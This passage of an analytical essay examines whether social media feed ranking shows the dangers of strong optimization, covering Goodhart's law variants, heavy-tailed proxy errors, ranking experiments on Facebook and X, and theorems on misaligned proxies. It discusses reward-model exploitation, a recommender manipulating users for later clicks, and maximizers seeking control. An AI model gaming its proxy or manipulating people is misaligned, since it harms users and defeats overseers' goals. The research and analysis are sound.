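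In the regressional variant, selecting for a high score also selects for error. With $r=0.3$, a post that scores four standard deviations above average has an expected value only 1.2 standard deviations above average. Manheim and Garrabrant say no inexact metric can avoid this. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on the theory of agents, describes this variant as the easiest to beat, because someone who knows the size of the error can discount the score accordingly. In a feed, shrinking every score by the same factor leaves the order unchanged, so discounting helps only where some scores are less reliable than others, as with new posts.

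The extremal variant appears when selection reaches a region where the old relationship no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds its design limit. Similarly, someone who watches a channel for twenty minutes probably likes it, but if she watches until five in the morning, the extra hours are much weaker evidence that she is glad to be watching. *Embedded Agency* describes this variant as harder to anticipate because behavior can change sharply with little warning.

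Causal Goodhart effects come from intervening on something that is only correlated with the goal. Close friends comment on each other's posts, so comments are a fair sign of closeness, but a feed that provokes more comments doesn't make people closer. Adversarial Goodhart effects require other people with their own aims. The standard example is a probably embellished story from colonial India, in which officials paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the reward. Creators who beg for replies are doing much the same thing. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) argues that the online environment and current business practices make such failures worse.

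Selection alone is enough to cause the regressional and extremal variants of Goodhart's law, so both can occur in a ranking stack even if its users and creators never change. The causal variant depends on how the feed affects people, and the adversarial variant depends on how creators respond. Engineers who test a new ranker on recorded data will therefore miss the last two.

Strathern's wording can also be true while optimization still helps. In the normal model with $r=0.3$, the correlation between score and value among the top 1% of posts is only about 0.10, because those posts have similar scores, but they are still better than average. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) calls this case benign. It proves that when value and error are both normal and value varies more than error, the expected value keeps rising in proportion to the score threshold,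 even as the correlation among the selected items falls to zero. The formula above gives the same pattern for any positive correlation.

### When more search makes things worse

The benign result assumes that very large errors are extremely rare, but a heavy-tailed distribution produces them more often. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models the score as the sum of true value and an independent error. If the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than the value, selecting for higher and higher scores eventually yields no more value than picking at random, because extreme scores then almost always come from extreme errors. If the error has a thin enough tail and value has no upper limit, the expected true value grows without limit.

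The outcome can also be worse than random. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, construct a case in which the worst items have the largest errors, so stronger selection lowers the expected value without limit.

As a crude example of how this could happen in a feed, suppose ordinary posts follow the normal model with $r=0.3$, but one post in 10,000 is bait that always gets the highest score and has a true value one standard deviation below average. This is rare contamination rather than a heavy tail, but the effect is similar.

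| Candidates | Chance the pool contains bait | Gain without bait | Gain with bait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | 0.97 | 0.78 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 1.16 | −0.21 |
| 100,000 | Over 99.9% | 1.32 | −1.00 |

Here a larger search turns a gain into a loss. A classifier that removed 99% of the bait would raise the last figure back to 1.10, so demoting bait well can help far more than ranking ordinary posts better.

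El-Mhamdi and Hoang also built a toy recommender to show that a high correlation offers little protection. Each item is a number, and the simulated user's current taste mixes her intrinsic preference with what she has already seen. The designers' measure is correct about her preference but gives it ten times too much weight, so it underestimates how much the recommendations change her. Across 100,000 sampled candidate algorithms, the correlation between measured and true satisfaction was 0.8. The best possible algorithm had a true score of 56,539. The one with the highest measured score had a true score of 986, less than 2% of that. The formula for normal distributions would have predicted a gain of 3.5 standard deviations.

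This resembles a company choosing between versions of its feed using tests too short to show how people change. However, the toy model gives enormous rewards for near-perfect matches, which makes such a collapse more likely. El-Mhamdi and Hoang themselves consider it suggestive but not compelling.

They also derive a rough rule for scores with power-law errors, a common kind of heavy tail. At a correlation of 0.9, selecting anything narrower than the top 49% may be counterproductive. A feed that shows 30 posts of 1,500 selects the top 2%, and by this rule it would need a correlation of about 0.9998, far higher than any feed achieves. Yet Facebook's ranked feed kept people on the platform longer than a chronological one, so its errors can't have been as bad as the rule assumes, at least for that target. Its demotions may have removed some of the worst errors.

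The value formula's score is also bounded, because a probability can't exceed 100%. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded score rules out the catastrophic result in theory. But the bound can be high enough to allow large errors. With X's August 2026 weights, a post that someone was certain to share by copying the link would get 20 points for that alone, about 450 times the total for the useful post in the earlier example.

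Kwa and colleagues checked two models that score chatbots' answers during training. The scores of ordinary text looked roughly normally distributed, which suggests thin-tailed errors. Companies could run the same check on their ranking scores. For feeds, the best public evidence is only a hint, but it suggests heavy-tailed errors. Most of Facebook's 20 most-viewed posts and links in 2021 and 2022 failed basic quality checks, and a heavy tail would show first among such extreme posts. But views differ from ranking scores because posts also spread through shares and links.

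### Range, foresight, knowledge and resistance

A chess program applies many bits of optimization power in choosing its moves but poses no danger to its opponent, so people who worry about strong optimizers must also have other qualities in mind.

One is the range of actions, which runs from the ranking model's bare forecasts to anything that creators are able to film or write.

Planning depth is how far ahead a system looks when it chooses. Chess programs look many moves ahead, whereas most ranking systems predict only a user's response to a single post.

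The third quality is how well the system models the user. X's ranking model predicts dozens of different reactions, but only to the next post. To steer someone, a system would need to predict how the posts it shows her today will affect her reactions next month. Companies learn something about these effects from surveys and long experiments, but mostly as averages over large groups.

The last thing to measure is resistance to correction. Some theorists define an optimizing system as one that moves toward the same small set of end states from many starting points and returns to its course after a disturbance. A thermostat meets this definition in a modest way, because it turns up the heating when someone opens a window, but it doesn't stop anyone from changing the setting. Protecting the target is a separate ability from recovering from disturbances, and it is more worrying.

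A ranking stack recovers from small disturbances. If a popular account disappears, the program sorts the remaining posts and fills the slot. It does nothing to protect its weights, but companies do defend their targets, as Facebook's slow retreat from rewarding anger showed. Outsiders can still force changes. *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (Veiga, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Meta reached an $18 billion settlement with 48 US states over social media's effects on teenagers' mental health. Meta agreed to take steps to keep children under 13 off Instagram and Facebook and to put teenagers in age-appropriate accounts. The settlement was a substantial correction, equal to about 28% of Meta's third-quarter revenue, but it came many years after the first complaints.

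Small features are easier to correct than a feed's main target. In July 2026, Meta withdrew an Instagram tool that let people generate images by tagging public accounts, and admitted it had "missed the mark" (Miller, *Meta shuts down AI tool after backlash over public Instagram accounts*, 2026). Removing the tool probably cost Meta little, but changing the feed's main target could cost it a great deal.

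The table applies these yardsticks to the four things that people call "the algorithm". The ratings are rough judgments.

| Meaning of "the algorithm" | Range of actions | Planning depth | Model of the user | Resistance to correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking model | None: it only forecasts | One response | Detailed for immediate reactions, poor for lasting change | None |
| Ranking stack | Narrow: order or hide existing posts | Usually one response, sometimes hours | The same forecasts, plus a few rules | Almost none |
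| Company and its experiments | Wide: change the stack, the app or the business | Weeks in tests, years in managers' plans | Forecasts, surveys and average effects | Considerable, but law and public pressure can overcome it |
| Creators and users together | Very wide: make any kind of post | Individual plans, no common one | Scattered knowledge of particular audiences | High, since nobody can edit their habits |

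The strongest claims about feeds tend to combine cells from different rows, such as the stack's speed, the company's planning and the creators' inventiveness. These do work together to some extent, but information passes between the stack, the company and the creators slowly and with a lot of noise. Engineers can convey a change in strategy to the ranking model only by altering its training data, its labels or the weights on its forecasts, and creators learn mostly from view counts.

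The system in the last row is also the least like a single optimizer. If X stops rewarding replies, creators who want attention will look for whatever X rewards next, so the pursuit of attention is very hard to suppress. But creators compete with each other for attention, and they don't share a goal of bringing about any particular state of the world.

### From choosing posts to making them

Generative AI could widen the stack's range of actions, because a system that makes posts isn't limited to what people have already uploaded. Choosing from a pool of 100 million existing posts gives about 27 bits of possibilities. Writing a 20-word post, with each word chosen from a thousand, gives $10^{60}$ possibilities, or about 199 bits, and video allows far more.

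Companies have tried feeds of this kind, with mixed results. Meta had launched Vibes, a feed of AI-made video, by October 2025, when Dorn (2025) asked in *Doomscrolling on Vibes, Meta's new AI slop feed* whether TikTok's model could work with hardly any humans involved. OpenAI shut down Sora, its social network for AI-generated video, in March 2026 because it used too much computing power, Constantin (2026) reports in *Sam Altman deleted TikTok because he could not stop scrolling*. Choosing an existing video costs a platform almost nothing, but making one for a single viewer may cost more than her attention is worth. That obstacle will shrink as generation gets cheaper.

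Ordinary feeds are also taking in more AI-generated content. In October 2025, Mark Zuckerberg told investors that AI would "add yet another huge corpus of content" to Meta's recommendations (Roth, *Mark Zuckerberg is excited to add more AI content*). If people use AI to make posts and the recommender then chooses among them, the stack has the same actions as before but a larger pool. Under the selection formula, the larger pool matters little. At a correlation of 0.3, going from 100 million posts to a billion raises the gain only from 1.71 to 1.83.

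The change would be much bigger if a company trained the generator on its ranking model's forecasts, because training can shift the whole distribution of posts, while selection can only find the best items in it. If the generator's average post were one standard deviation more valuable than today's average, that would add twice as much value as going from a thousand candidates to a million.

A generator trained this way would also learn the ranking model's mistakes. Kwa and colleagues similarly searched for text that would score highly with one of their chatbot-scoring models. The best string scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for ordinary answers. The gain was modest, but a chatbot would practically never write that string, so choosing among ordinary answers would not have found it. In a feed, the equivalent might be a video with no recognizable subject that people still can't stop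 watching.

Generating posts wouldn't lengthen a feed's planning horizon, because a generator rewarded for immediate viewing is as short-sighted as a ranker trained on it. But it would remove the safeguard that someone has to think of a post and want to publish it before a feed can show it. Few people will produce a series of videos designed to exploit one stranger's loneliness. A generator could make them for a single viewer at any time.

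### When billions of choices add up

People who consider feeds powerful can reply that looking at one slot or one post is a mistake. If a billion people each see 100 posts a day, the platform makes 100 billion choices daily, and even if each choice has only a slight influence, the total could be enormous.

Whether the bits add up depends on the goal. Someone who sets 21 coins to heads has exerted 21 bits of optimization if the goal was 21 heads, but only one bit if the goal was more heads than tails, because chance would achieve that half the time. A feed makes its choices one at a time, for local reasons. Those choices add up to a strong effect on the world only if some overall outcome depends on all of them together.

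Yudkowsky's essay also gives a reason not to count each choice separately. Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov, had to find good moves in every game, but building it was a single piece of work for its programmers. Similarly, a feed that applies one formula 100 billion times a day is repeating one decision, which extends the formula's reach but takes no more ingenuity.

How much a feed influences people is a separate question from how ingenious it is, and small influences can add up. Suppose each post shifts a person's opinion on some question by one ten-thousandth of a standard deviation, and she sees 36,500 posts a year. If every shift is in the same direction, they add up to 3.65 standard deviations, a very large change, but if the directions are random, the typical total is about 0.02, far too small to notice.

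The total change also depends on how quickly she forgets. If every shift is in the same direction, her opinion moves by 0.01 standard deviations a day. The total levels off at one standard deviation if 1% of the accumulated change fades daily, but at 0.1 if 10% does. Small effects therefore add up when they push the same way, last a long time and meet little opposition from friends, work or other media.

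Personalization makes a feed less likely to push the whole population in one direction, because it shows cooking to cooks and football to football fans. A personalized feed can still push one person steadily in the same direction. The parts of the system that all users share are more likely to move everyone together. When Facebook gave comments a large weight, the change favored posts that provoke comments in every feed and gave publishers everywhere the same reason to make more of them.

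Even then, a large total effect doesn't require a strong optimizer. Lead pipes can harm every resident of a city for decades without optimizing for anything. A feed with a billion users would harm a million people if it left 0.1% of them worse off, and a crude formula applied without foresight could do that. The harm would be just as real, but it would come from scale, and engineers who found the cause could remove it without the system adapting to get around the fix.

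## How large the measured effects of ranking are

Companies and academics have measured the effects of ranking by removing it for a random group of users, usually by giving them a chronological feed with the newest posts first, and comparing them with users who keep the ranked feed. This is more direct than counting how selective a feed is, which doesn't show how much the selection affects users. The experiments have measured outcomes that ranking is meant to increase, such as time spent, and outcomes that companies don't normally target, such as political attitudes.

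### Time spent and return visits

According to Cunningham, people with engagement-ranked feeds typically spend 10% to 99% more time on a platform in the long run than people with chronological feeds, and the number of daily users is 1% to 9% higher. The ranges spell out "double-digit" and "single-digit" percentages, so they indicate orders of magnitude rather than margins of error.

The effect of removing engagement ranking takes time to appear. In a 2018 Facebook test, time spent had fallen by only 3% after ten days without it, but was still falling at a roughly constant rate. At that rate the loss would have reached 20% after about 67 days, though it would probably have leveled off at some point. The test removed only part of the ranking system, because the feed kept Facebook's rules on variety and on harmful or low-quality posts.

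In the best-documented experiment, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues gave randomly chosen volunteers on Facebook and Instagram a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 US election (*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, 2023). Time spent fell by 10% on Instagram, compared with the 20% fall on Facebook mentioned earlier. The published results don't include the effect on daily users.

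These volunteers were unusually heavy users. The Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023) reports that those with the ranked feed spent 73% more time per day than the average monthly user in the United States, and those with the chronological feed spent 37% more. The drop from 1.73 to 1.37 times the average is about 21%, which matches the Facebook figure. The difference between the volunteers and other users was larger than the difference between the feeds.

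### Three months without ranking, and no change in attitudes

Besides increasing posts from untrustworthy sources, as described earlier, the chronological feed increased political posts by 15.2% on Facebook and 4.8% on Instagram. But on Facebook it also reduced uncivil posts by 43% and showed people more posts from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences.

None of this significantly changed people's political knowledge, their positions on issues or their affective polarization (how much more warmly they feel toward their own party than toward the other). According to Tech Policy Press, the researchers had hypothesized that the chronological feed would reduce polarization. The experiment was large enough to detect a change in affective polarization of about 0.03 standard deviations, so the null result rules out anything much larger over that period. Individual changes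 in content could still have done harm, because more untrustworthy material and less incivility could have pushed attitudes in opposite directions.

Two other experiments in the same project changed the feed more selectively. One removed reshared posts from Facebook feeds, which cut political news by more than half and content from untrustworthy sources by 30.6%. Polarization didn't change significantly, but people knew less about the news, because reshares had also brought them much reliable reporting. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023), by Brendan Nyhan and colleagues, describes the other experiment, in which Facebook cut posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third for 23,377 users. These users saw more content from the other side and less uncivil language. The team found no measurable effect on any of eight attitudes, including affective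 polarization and belief in false claims.

Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker, who led the academic side of the project, said they didn't know why attitudes hadn't changed. They suggested that a few months might be too short, that the platforms had already existed for many years, or that people have many other sources of information.

### What ranking promotes on Twitter and X

An effect on attitudes has to start with the posts people see, and the evidence from Twitter about those posts is clearer. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, studied 806 US users in February 2023. They collected the first ten tweets in each user's ranked feed and the ten newest tweets from accounts that user followed, then had the user rate all of them in random order. The table shows how the ranked tweets differed from the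 chronological ones, in standard deviations.

| Rating | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this | +0.06 | −0.18 |

If the ratings followed a normal distribution, a difference of 0.47 standard deviations would mean that a randomly chosen ranked tweet is angrier than a randomly chosen chronological one about 63% of the time. Ranked political tweets were also more partisan and more hostile to the other side, both by 0.24 standard deviations. They made readers feel worse about the opposing party (by 0.17) and slightly better about their own (by 0.08).

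Readers of the ranked feed reported more of all four emotions in the survey, including happiness. Milli and colleagues had expected them to be happier and less angry, since companies test their rankings for retention. The ranking seems to have favored tweets that provoked a reaction, whether pleasant or unpleasant.

The last row of the table most directly measures the gap between engagement and satisfaction. Overall, users liked the ranked selection very slightly better than the newest tweets. They liked its political tweets less, even though Twitter's own experiments had found that ranking increased time on the platform. As an exercise, Milli and colleagues built a third feed from the ten tweets each person most wanted to see. Its tweets were less angry and less partisan, but mostly because it dropped tweets from the reader's political opponents. Hostility toward those opponents stayed about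 the same.

Epstein and colleagues measured a similar gap in a survey of X users. They ranked each user's values by importance and correlated that order with how common each value was in posts by accounts the user followed. The average correlation was 0.302 (95% interval 0.284 to 0.320), so people tend to follow accounts that share their values. They then correlated the same order with how much X's feed ranking amplified posts expressing each value, and the average was −0.150 (−0.169 to −0.132). The interval is narrow, but the relationship is weak, accounting for only about 2% of the variation in the rankings.

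The correlation was also stronger for Democrats (−0.229) than for Republicans (−0.041), and in a replication the Republican correlation was slightly positive (0.037). The general claim that X amplifies what users disagree with is therefore much better supported for Democrats than for Republicans.

People tended to like and repost posts that fit their values, with correlations from 0.22 to 0.41. Only replies showed almost no correlation, at −0.070 for Democrats and 0.056 for Republicans. The likely cause is therefore narrower than Stanford HAI's article suggests when it says the study found that people engage more with content they disagree with. The engagement figures come from 961 actions by 149 people, too few to settle the cause.

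*Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* (Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi, 2023) compared how often tweets of different popularity appeared in users' feeds with how often they would have appeared without ranking. Tweets with no likes appeared 88% less often (interval 86% to 91%). Quoted tweets appeared about 110% more often across most of the range of quote counts, but only 34% more often near the top of that range. Neither result shows that ranking pushes everything toward the most provocative extreme.

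### Experiments that did change attitudes

X's feed has also produced the clearest evidence that ranking can change political opinions. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid 4,965 US users to use either the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. Before the experiment, 76% of them had used the ranked feed and 24% the chronological one, so the researchers could measure the effect of switching ranking on separately from the effect of switching it off.

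Turning on the ranked feed moved opinions in a conservative direction. Of the people who were moved from the chronological feed to the ranked one, 25.2% considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. The table gives the broader measures in standard deviations, with 95% intervals.

| Effect of switching ranking on | Estimate | Interval |
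|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | 0.14 | 0.03 to 0.25 |
| Conservative policy priorities | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.20 |
| Seeing the Trump investigations as unacceptable | 0.08 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | 0.12 | 0.03 to 0.21 |
| All policy and news attitudes combined | 0.12 | 0.04 to 0.21 |

Switching ranking off had no significant effect on any of the attitudes measured, including affective polarization and party loyalty. Engagement fell by 0.06, which was also not significant.

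Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to changes in whom people follow. Compared with the chronological feed, the ranked feed contained 58% fewer posts from news organizations and 27% more from political activists. People who switched to the ranked feed began following more conservative activists, and they would keep seeing posts from those accounts even if they switched back. By the end, their chronological feeds contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched.

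If this explanation is right, the 2020 experiments are weaker evidence that ranking has little effect on attitudes. The Facebook volunteers had used a ranked feed for years, so removing it for three months could leave their attitudes unchanged even if ranking had helped form them.

The evidence for persistence is weaker than the evidence for the initial shift. People on the chronological feed had chosen it, and they were somewhat older, better educated and more interested in news. Adjusting for these differences didn't remove the asymmetry, but the two groups may also differ in ways the survey didn't measure. The groups that produced the positive result were also fairly small (580 and 626 people).

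The conservative shift may have been unintended. An earlier study found that Twitter's ranking already favored right-wing content in 2016, long before Elon Musk bought the company. A system that ranks posts only by engagement could shift opinion as a side effect if one side's activists attract more engagement.

Researchers have also changed attitudes by doing the reordering themselves. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, wrote a browser extension that intercepted X's feed and used a language model to find hostile political posts. A post counted as hostile if it showed at least four of eight features, such as animosity toward the other party, support for political violence or opposition to bipartisanship. These posts made up about a tenth of an average feed. The experiment involved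 1,256 people in the summer of 2024, with three days of ordinary use followed by seven of reordering.

People who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.11 degrees warmer toward the other party on a 100-degree scale (interval 0.15 to 4.06). Those who saw more became 2.48 degrees colder (0.17 to 4.79). Piccardi and colleagues equate each change to roughly three years of the national trend in polarization. Both intervals come close to zero, so the true effects could be much smaller. The similarity of the two effects is also odd, since the experiment pushed down an average of 85 hostile posts a day for the first group and added only 11 for the second. In surveys inside the feed, people who saw fewer hostile posts were also less angry and less sad, but these differences had disappeared by the end of the experiment.

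It is less clear whether the reranking reduced engagement on X. The 2024 text reports no significant change in time spent, likes or reposts. The final version, *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, still puts the change in feelings at about two points, but according to The Decoder, it also found that people whose feeds showed less partisan animosity spent less time on X and gave fewer likes. ScienceBlog reports that they engaged at slightly higher rates with the posts they did see.

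*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such changes last in a larger experiment, using a similar extension on Facebook, Reddit and X with 9,386 people from September 2024 to February 2025. The experiment randomly assigned people to their normal feeds or to one of five alternatives. One alternative ranked compassionate and curious posts higher, and another added news from credible outlets. Taken together, the alternatives reduced affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's feelings about the two parties narrowed by about 1.5 degrees on the 100-degree scale.

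This effect is small and only just statistically significant. Stray and colleagues preregistered ten main outcomes, and if none had a real effect, the usual 5% threshold would still produce half a false positive on average. They found no effect on well-being, news knowledge or support for partisan violence, and people reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. Daily use fell by 22 seconds on Facebook and 12 on Reddit but rose by 19 on X. Feeds designed to reduce hostility may therefore have little effect on how much people use a platform, although total use across the three still fell slightly.

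### YouTube and automated accounts

Researchers have also audited YouTube by having automated accounts play a scripted series of videos and recording what the site recommends next. Because a script selects the videos, these audits can show what the recommender offers separately from users' own choices, but not what people would choose to watch or whether the videos would change their minds. A script that always follows the top recommendation may also reach videos that few people would.

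Milli and colleagues cite studies in which people often reached extreme YouTube channels through their subscriptions or links on other sites. The studies came after many people suspected YouTube of leading viewers step by step to extreme videos. Gauthier and colleagues summarize the research on YouTube and Google's search engine as finding little evidence of filter bubbles.

This counts against the idea that YouTube's recommender routinely radicalizes people, but a subscription may itself result from an earlier recommendation, much as X's ranked feed led people to follow new accounts. YouTube also demotes sensational videos, so an audit of the current site provides little evidence about what a recommender without those demotions would do.

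### Whether ranking changes use more than beliefs

Ranking appears to have large effects on use and small effects on beliefs. The table compares the main experiments.

| Experiment | Change to the feed | Length | Effect on use | Effect on attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Ranking off, Facebook | 3 months | Time −20% | None detected |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Ranking on, X | 7 weeks | Engagement +0.14 SD | Opinions moved by 0.12 SD; polarization unchanged |
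| Gauthier and colleagues | Ranking off, X | 7 weeks | Not significant | None detected |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Hostile posts lowered, X | 7 days | Slightly less, in the published version | 2.1 degrees warmer toward the other party |
| Stray and colleagues | Five alternative rankings, three platforms | Up to 6 months | Less than half a minute a day | Polarization −0.027 SD |

The Facebook result fits this conclusion. If the standard deviation of time spent on Facebook is about equal to the average, a 20% fall in time spent is about 0.2 standard deviations, which is more than six times the smallest change in polarization the experiment could detect.

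In the experiment on X, switching ranking on changed engagement and political opinions by nearly the same amount, and the intervals for the two estimates overlap almost completely. This result doesn't fit the apparent contrast between effects on use and effects on beliefs. Part of that contrast comes from reporting effects on use in percentages and effects on beliefs in standard deviations.

The effect also depends on which beliefs researchers measure. Neither Facebook's chronological feed nor X's changed how people felt about the two parties (affective polarization). Gauthier and colleagues suggest these feelings are too rigid to change in a few weeks. The opinions that changed on X were about current events, on which people may not have made up their minds. Affective polarization did change when researchers targeted hostile posts directly, perhaps because switching to a chronological feed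 changes many other things at once.

Effects on use aren't always large either. The five alternative rankings changed daily use by seconds, and in Facebook's 2018 test, use fell by only 3% in the first ten days. The effects of 10% or more come from removing engagement ranking altogether and measuring use after a longer period.

Ranking strongly affects which posts people see, moderately affects how long they stay, and has small effects on some of their attitudes. This may be because companies have spent years selecting changes that increase use and have rarely, if ever, selected for particular beliefs. Another possible explanation is that use is easier to change than attitudes. For example, if an app took ten seconds to load, people would spend much less time viewing it, but their politics wouldn't change.

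The experiment by Stray and colleagues helps to separate these explanations because they designed four of their five rankings specifically to reduce polarization. Even with beliefs as the target, the effect was tiny, which suggests that reordering posts is a weak way to change how people feel about political parties. But the test fell far short of what a platform could do, because the extension could work with only 30 to 50 posts at a time, it didn't affect phones, and nobody spent years refining the rankings against survey results.

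### What the experiments leave out

The ranked feeds in these experiments included demotions and other corrections, so a feed that maximized engagement without them could have larger effects. The ranked feed used for comparison can also change during a study. Meta's emergency measures around the 2020 election changed its ordinary ranked feed, and Gauthier and colleagues note that a platform can alter its algorithm without telling the researchers.

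Meta's involvement in the 2020 experiments is another reason for caution, although the academics had safeguards. Meta could reject a study design only on legal, privacy or practical grounds, it couldn't censor findings, and the academics had the final say over the text. But independent researchers can observe less of what users do. Gauthier and colleagues had to ask most participants whether they had stayed on the assigned feed, and about 85% said they mostly had. Browser extensions miss whatever people do on their phones.

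A more serious limit is that these experiments change the feeds of scattered individuals, while their friends, their news sources and the people who write the posts carry on as before. Suppose ranking shifts a person's attitude directly by $d$, and she also moves by a fraction $\lambda$ of the average shift among the people around her. If everyone's feed changed, the total effect would be

$$T=\frac{d}{1-\lambda}$$

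An experiment on isolated users measures only $d$. If $d$ is 0.027 standard deviations, as in the study by Stray and colleagues, the total would be 0.054 with $\lambda$ at 0.5 and 0.27 with $\lambda$ at 0.9, but nobody has measured $\lambda$ for a feed. The formula also leaves out creators, who would start writing for the new ranking. For both reasons, Stray and colleagues expect a platform-wide change to reduce polarization by more than their experiment did. Cunningham likewise thinks network effects make the true difference in use between ranked and chronological feeds larger than the tests show.

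The experiments are also short compared with the years people spend on these platforms. Stray and colleagues suspect they measured a stable effect, because users take about three months to adjust to a platform change and their participants had longer. But adjusting habits is different from forming political views, and six months of data can't show whether a shift of 0.027 standard deviations is the whole effect or would recur every six months. If it recurred and none of it faded, it would reach 0.54 standard deviations after ten years.

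## What the case can show about strong optimization

A shift of half a standard deviation in political attitudes would matter a great deal to a country, but it wouldn't settle the dispute about AI risk, which concerns what happens when a system optimizes an incomplete objective as far as it can. Before using feeds as evidence, we need to know what claims about such systems assume.

### The theorem and its assumptions

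In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell describe the world by $L$ attributes that a person values. More of each is better, but limited resources constrain how much of them the person can have. The person gives a robot a proxy that covers only $J<L$ of the attributes, and the robot gradually changes the world to raise the proxy's value.

Their worked example is a feed with four attributes: advertising revenue $r$, quality of engagement $e$, diversity of content $d$ and community well-being $w$. The true value is the sum of all four, and users' limited attention imposes the constraint

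$$r^2+e^2+d^2+w^2\le 100$$

Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity are harder, and well-being is extremely hard. In the example, the designers put only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy. The stages below start from invented values for a chronological feed with plenty of diversity and well-being.

| Stage | $r$ and $e$, each | $d$ and $w$, each | Proxy | True value |
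|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Balanced | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Late | 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| Proxy at its maximum | 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

Optimizing the proxy helps at first, then does harm. In the last step, the proxy rises by 1% while the true value falls by 12%. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell find that, whichever two attributes the designers choose, people eventually end up worse off than they were at the start.

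The loss stops at 14.14 here because pushing diversity or well-being below zero would free no more attention. The general theorem allows much larger losses. It gives conditions under which optimization eventually drives the true value below any level one cares to name:

- The proxy omits at least one attribute, and that attribute can fall far enough to do serious damage.
- Changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns can produce this, if each extra unit of an attribute adds less and less value for the resources it uses.
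- The proxy stays fixed, and the robot raises it as far as it can go.

A feed's proxy clearly omits things that people value. Feeds also partly meet the assumption about shared resources, since a post about one subject takes a place that another could have had. But on a feed that had reached its limits, any gain in an omitted attribute would lower the proxy. When Facebook stopped rewarding angry reactions, people saw less misinformation and their activity didn't fall, which is a sign that the system was well short of its maximum.

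Feeds also probably can't push the omitted attributes very low. A feed competes with friends, work and other media for influence over someone's life, and people can close the app. The proxy doesn't stay fixed either, because staff keep editing the weights.

The theorem is about the long run and gives no date by which the losses must appear. A decade of tolerable feeds therefore doesn't contradict it, even if feeds eventually meet all its conditions.

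*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) makes the role of ability more explicit. Its first baseline is a system that knows nothing about the world or its designers' wishes, such as an untrained robot that falls over and lies there. Its second is an extremely capable system that pursues an objective unrelated to what anyone wants. The paper calls a result catastrophic if it falls below a threshold between these two baselines, which means people would have been better off with the untrained robot.

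They prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable system with a fixed objective that rewards outcomes will produce such a result. To avoid it, the designers would have to give the system more information about what they want than is practical. Under the same conditions, simple or random behavior is safe, and limiting a system's capability by the right amount even produces valuable results.

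Feeds are supposed to be a test of the claim that a system able to push a fixed, incomplete objective close to its maximum will leave people far worse off if the things its designers left out compete with the things they included.

### Feeds as a warning

Nobody has published evidence that a live feed learned to change people in order to get more clicks later. Russell describes a simple algorithm doing this in *Human Compatible*. If it had happened on a live feed, his argument would be the most direct warning, because a simple algorithm would have found a harmful route that nobody had planned, and a more capable system could presumably find worse ones.

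Vendrov and Nixon's case in *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area* depends less on what feeds have already done. They estimate that people spend 2.4 billion hours a day on Facebook, YouTube and Netflix, or about 100 million person-years every year. If better recommenders would improve that time by 1%, people lose the equivalent of a million years of healthy life annually by using the present ones. One of them says he has "very low confidence" that the essay's numbers mean anything.

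Vendrov and Nixon mainly argue that feeds share several technical problems with advanced AI. Recommenders are a demanding test of robustness because intelligence agencies and marketers constantly attack them. Millions of users also provide feedback of varying quality, so researchers could learn how to infer what people want from imperfect signals. Vendrov and Nixon think companies underinvest in these problems because the research is hard and others would share the benefits.

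This version of the warning is mainly about people and companies. They gave billions of users systems built around easily measured targets before anyone knew how to measure what those users valued, and they could do the same with more capable systems.

### Feeds as reassurance

Feeds aren't Grace's main example, but her essay supplies the best theory for the reassuring reading. A utility maximizer always takes the action that best serves one consistent measure of value. Since almost any resource could help, it has a reason to control everything. But perfect maximization is computationally impossible, so every real system that pushes toward a goal is what she calls a pseudo-agent. Weak pseudo-agents are far from the ideal. For example, one could consist of a huge number of fixed responses that keep a house tidy, without any search for new ways to get houses tidied.

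Grace argues that the market may favor such systems. If strong maximizers tend to cause damage when their objectives are slightly wrong, customers will want something more predictable, just as employers often prefer staff who follow rules over staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways. She adds that the market would probably still choose more agency than is best for society, because some of the damage falls on others. Feeds fit both parts of this argument, since companies have made a lot of money from systems that mostly predict the next response and have been slower to fix harms that didn't reduce their own metrics.

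Grace's essay also gives short time horizons as a reason to worry less. Someone who cares only about winning a timed chess game has no reason to spend the game raising money for better chess training. Even the feeds trained by reinforcement learning mostly optimize for outcomes within hours or days, which is too short a period to reward a long campaign for power.

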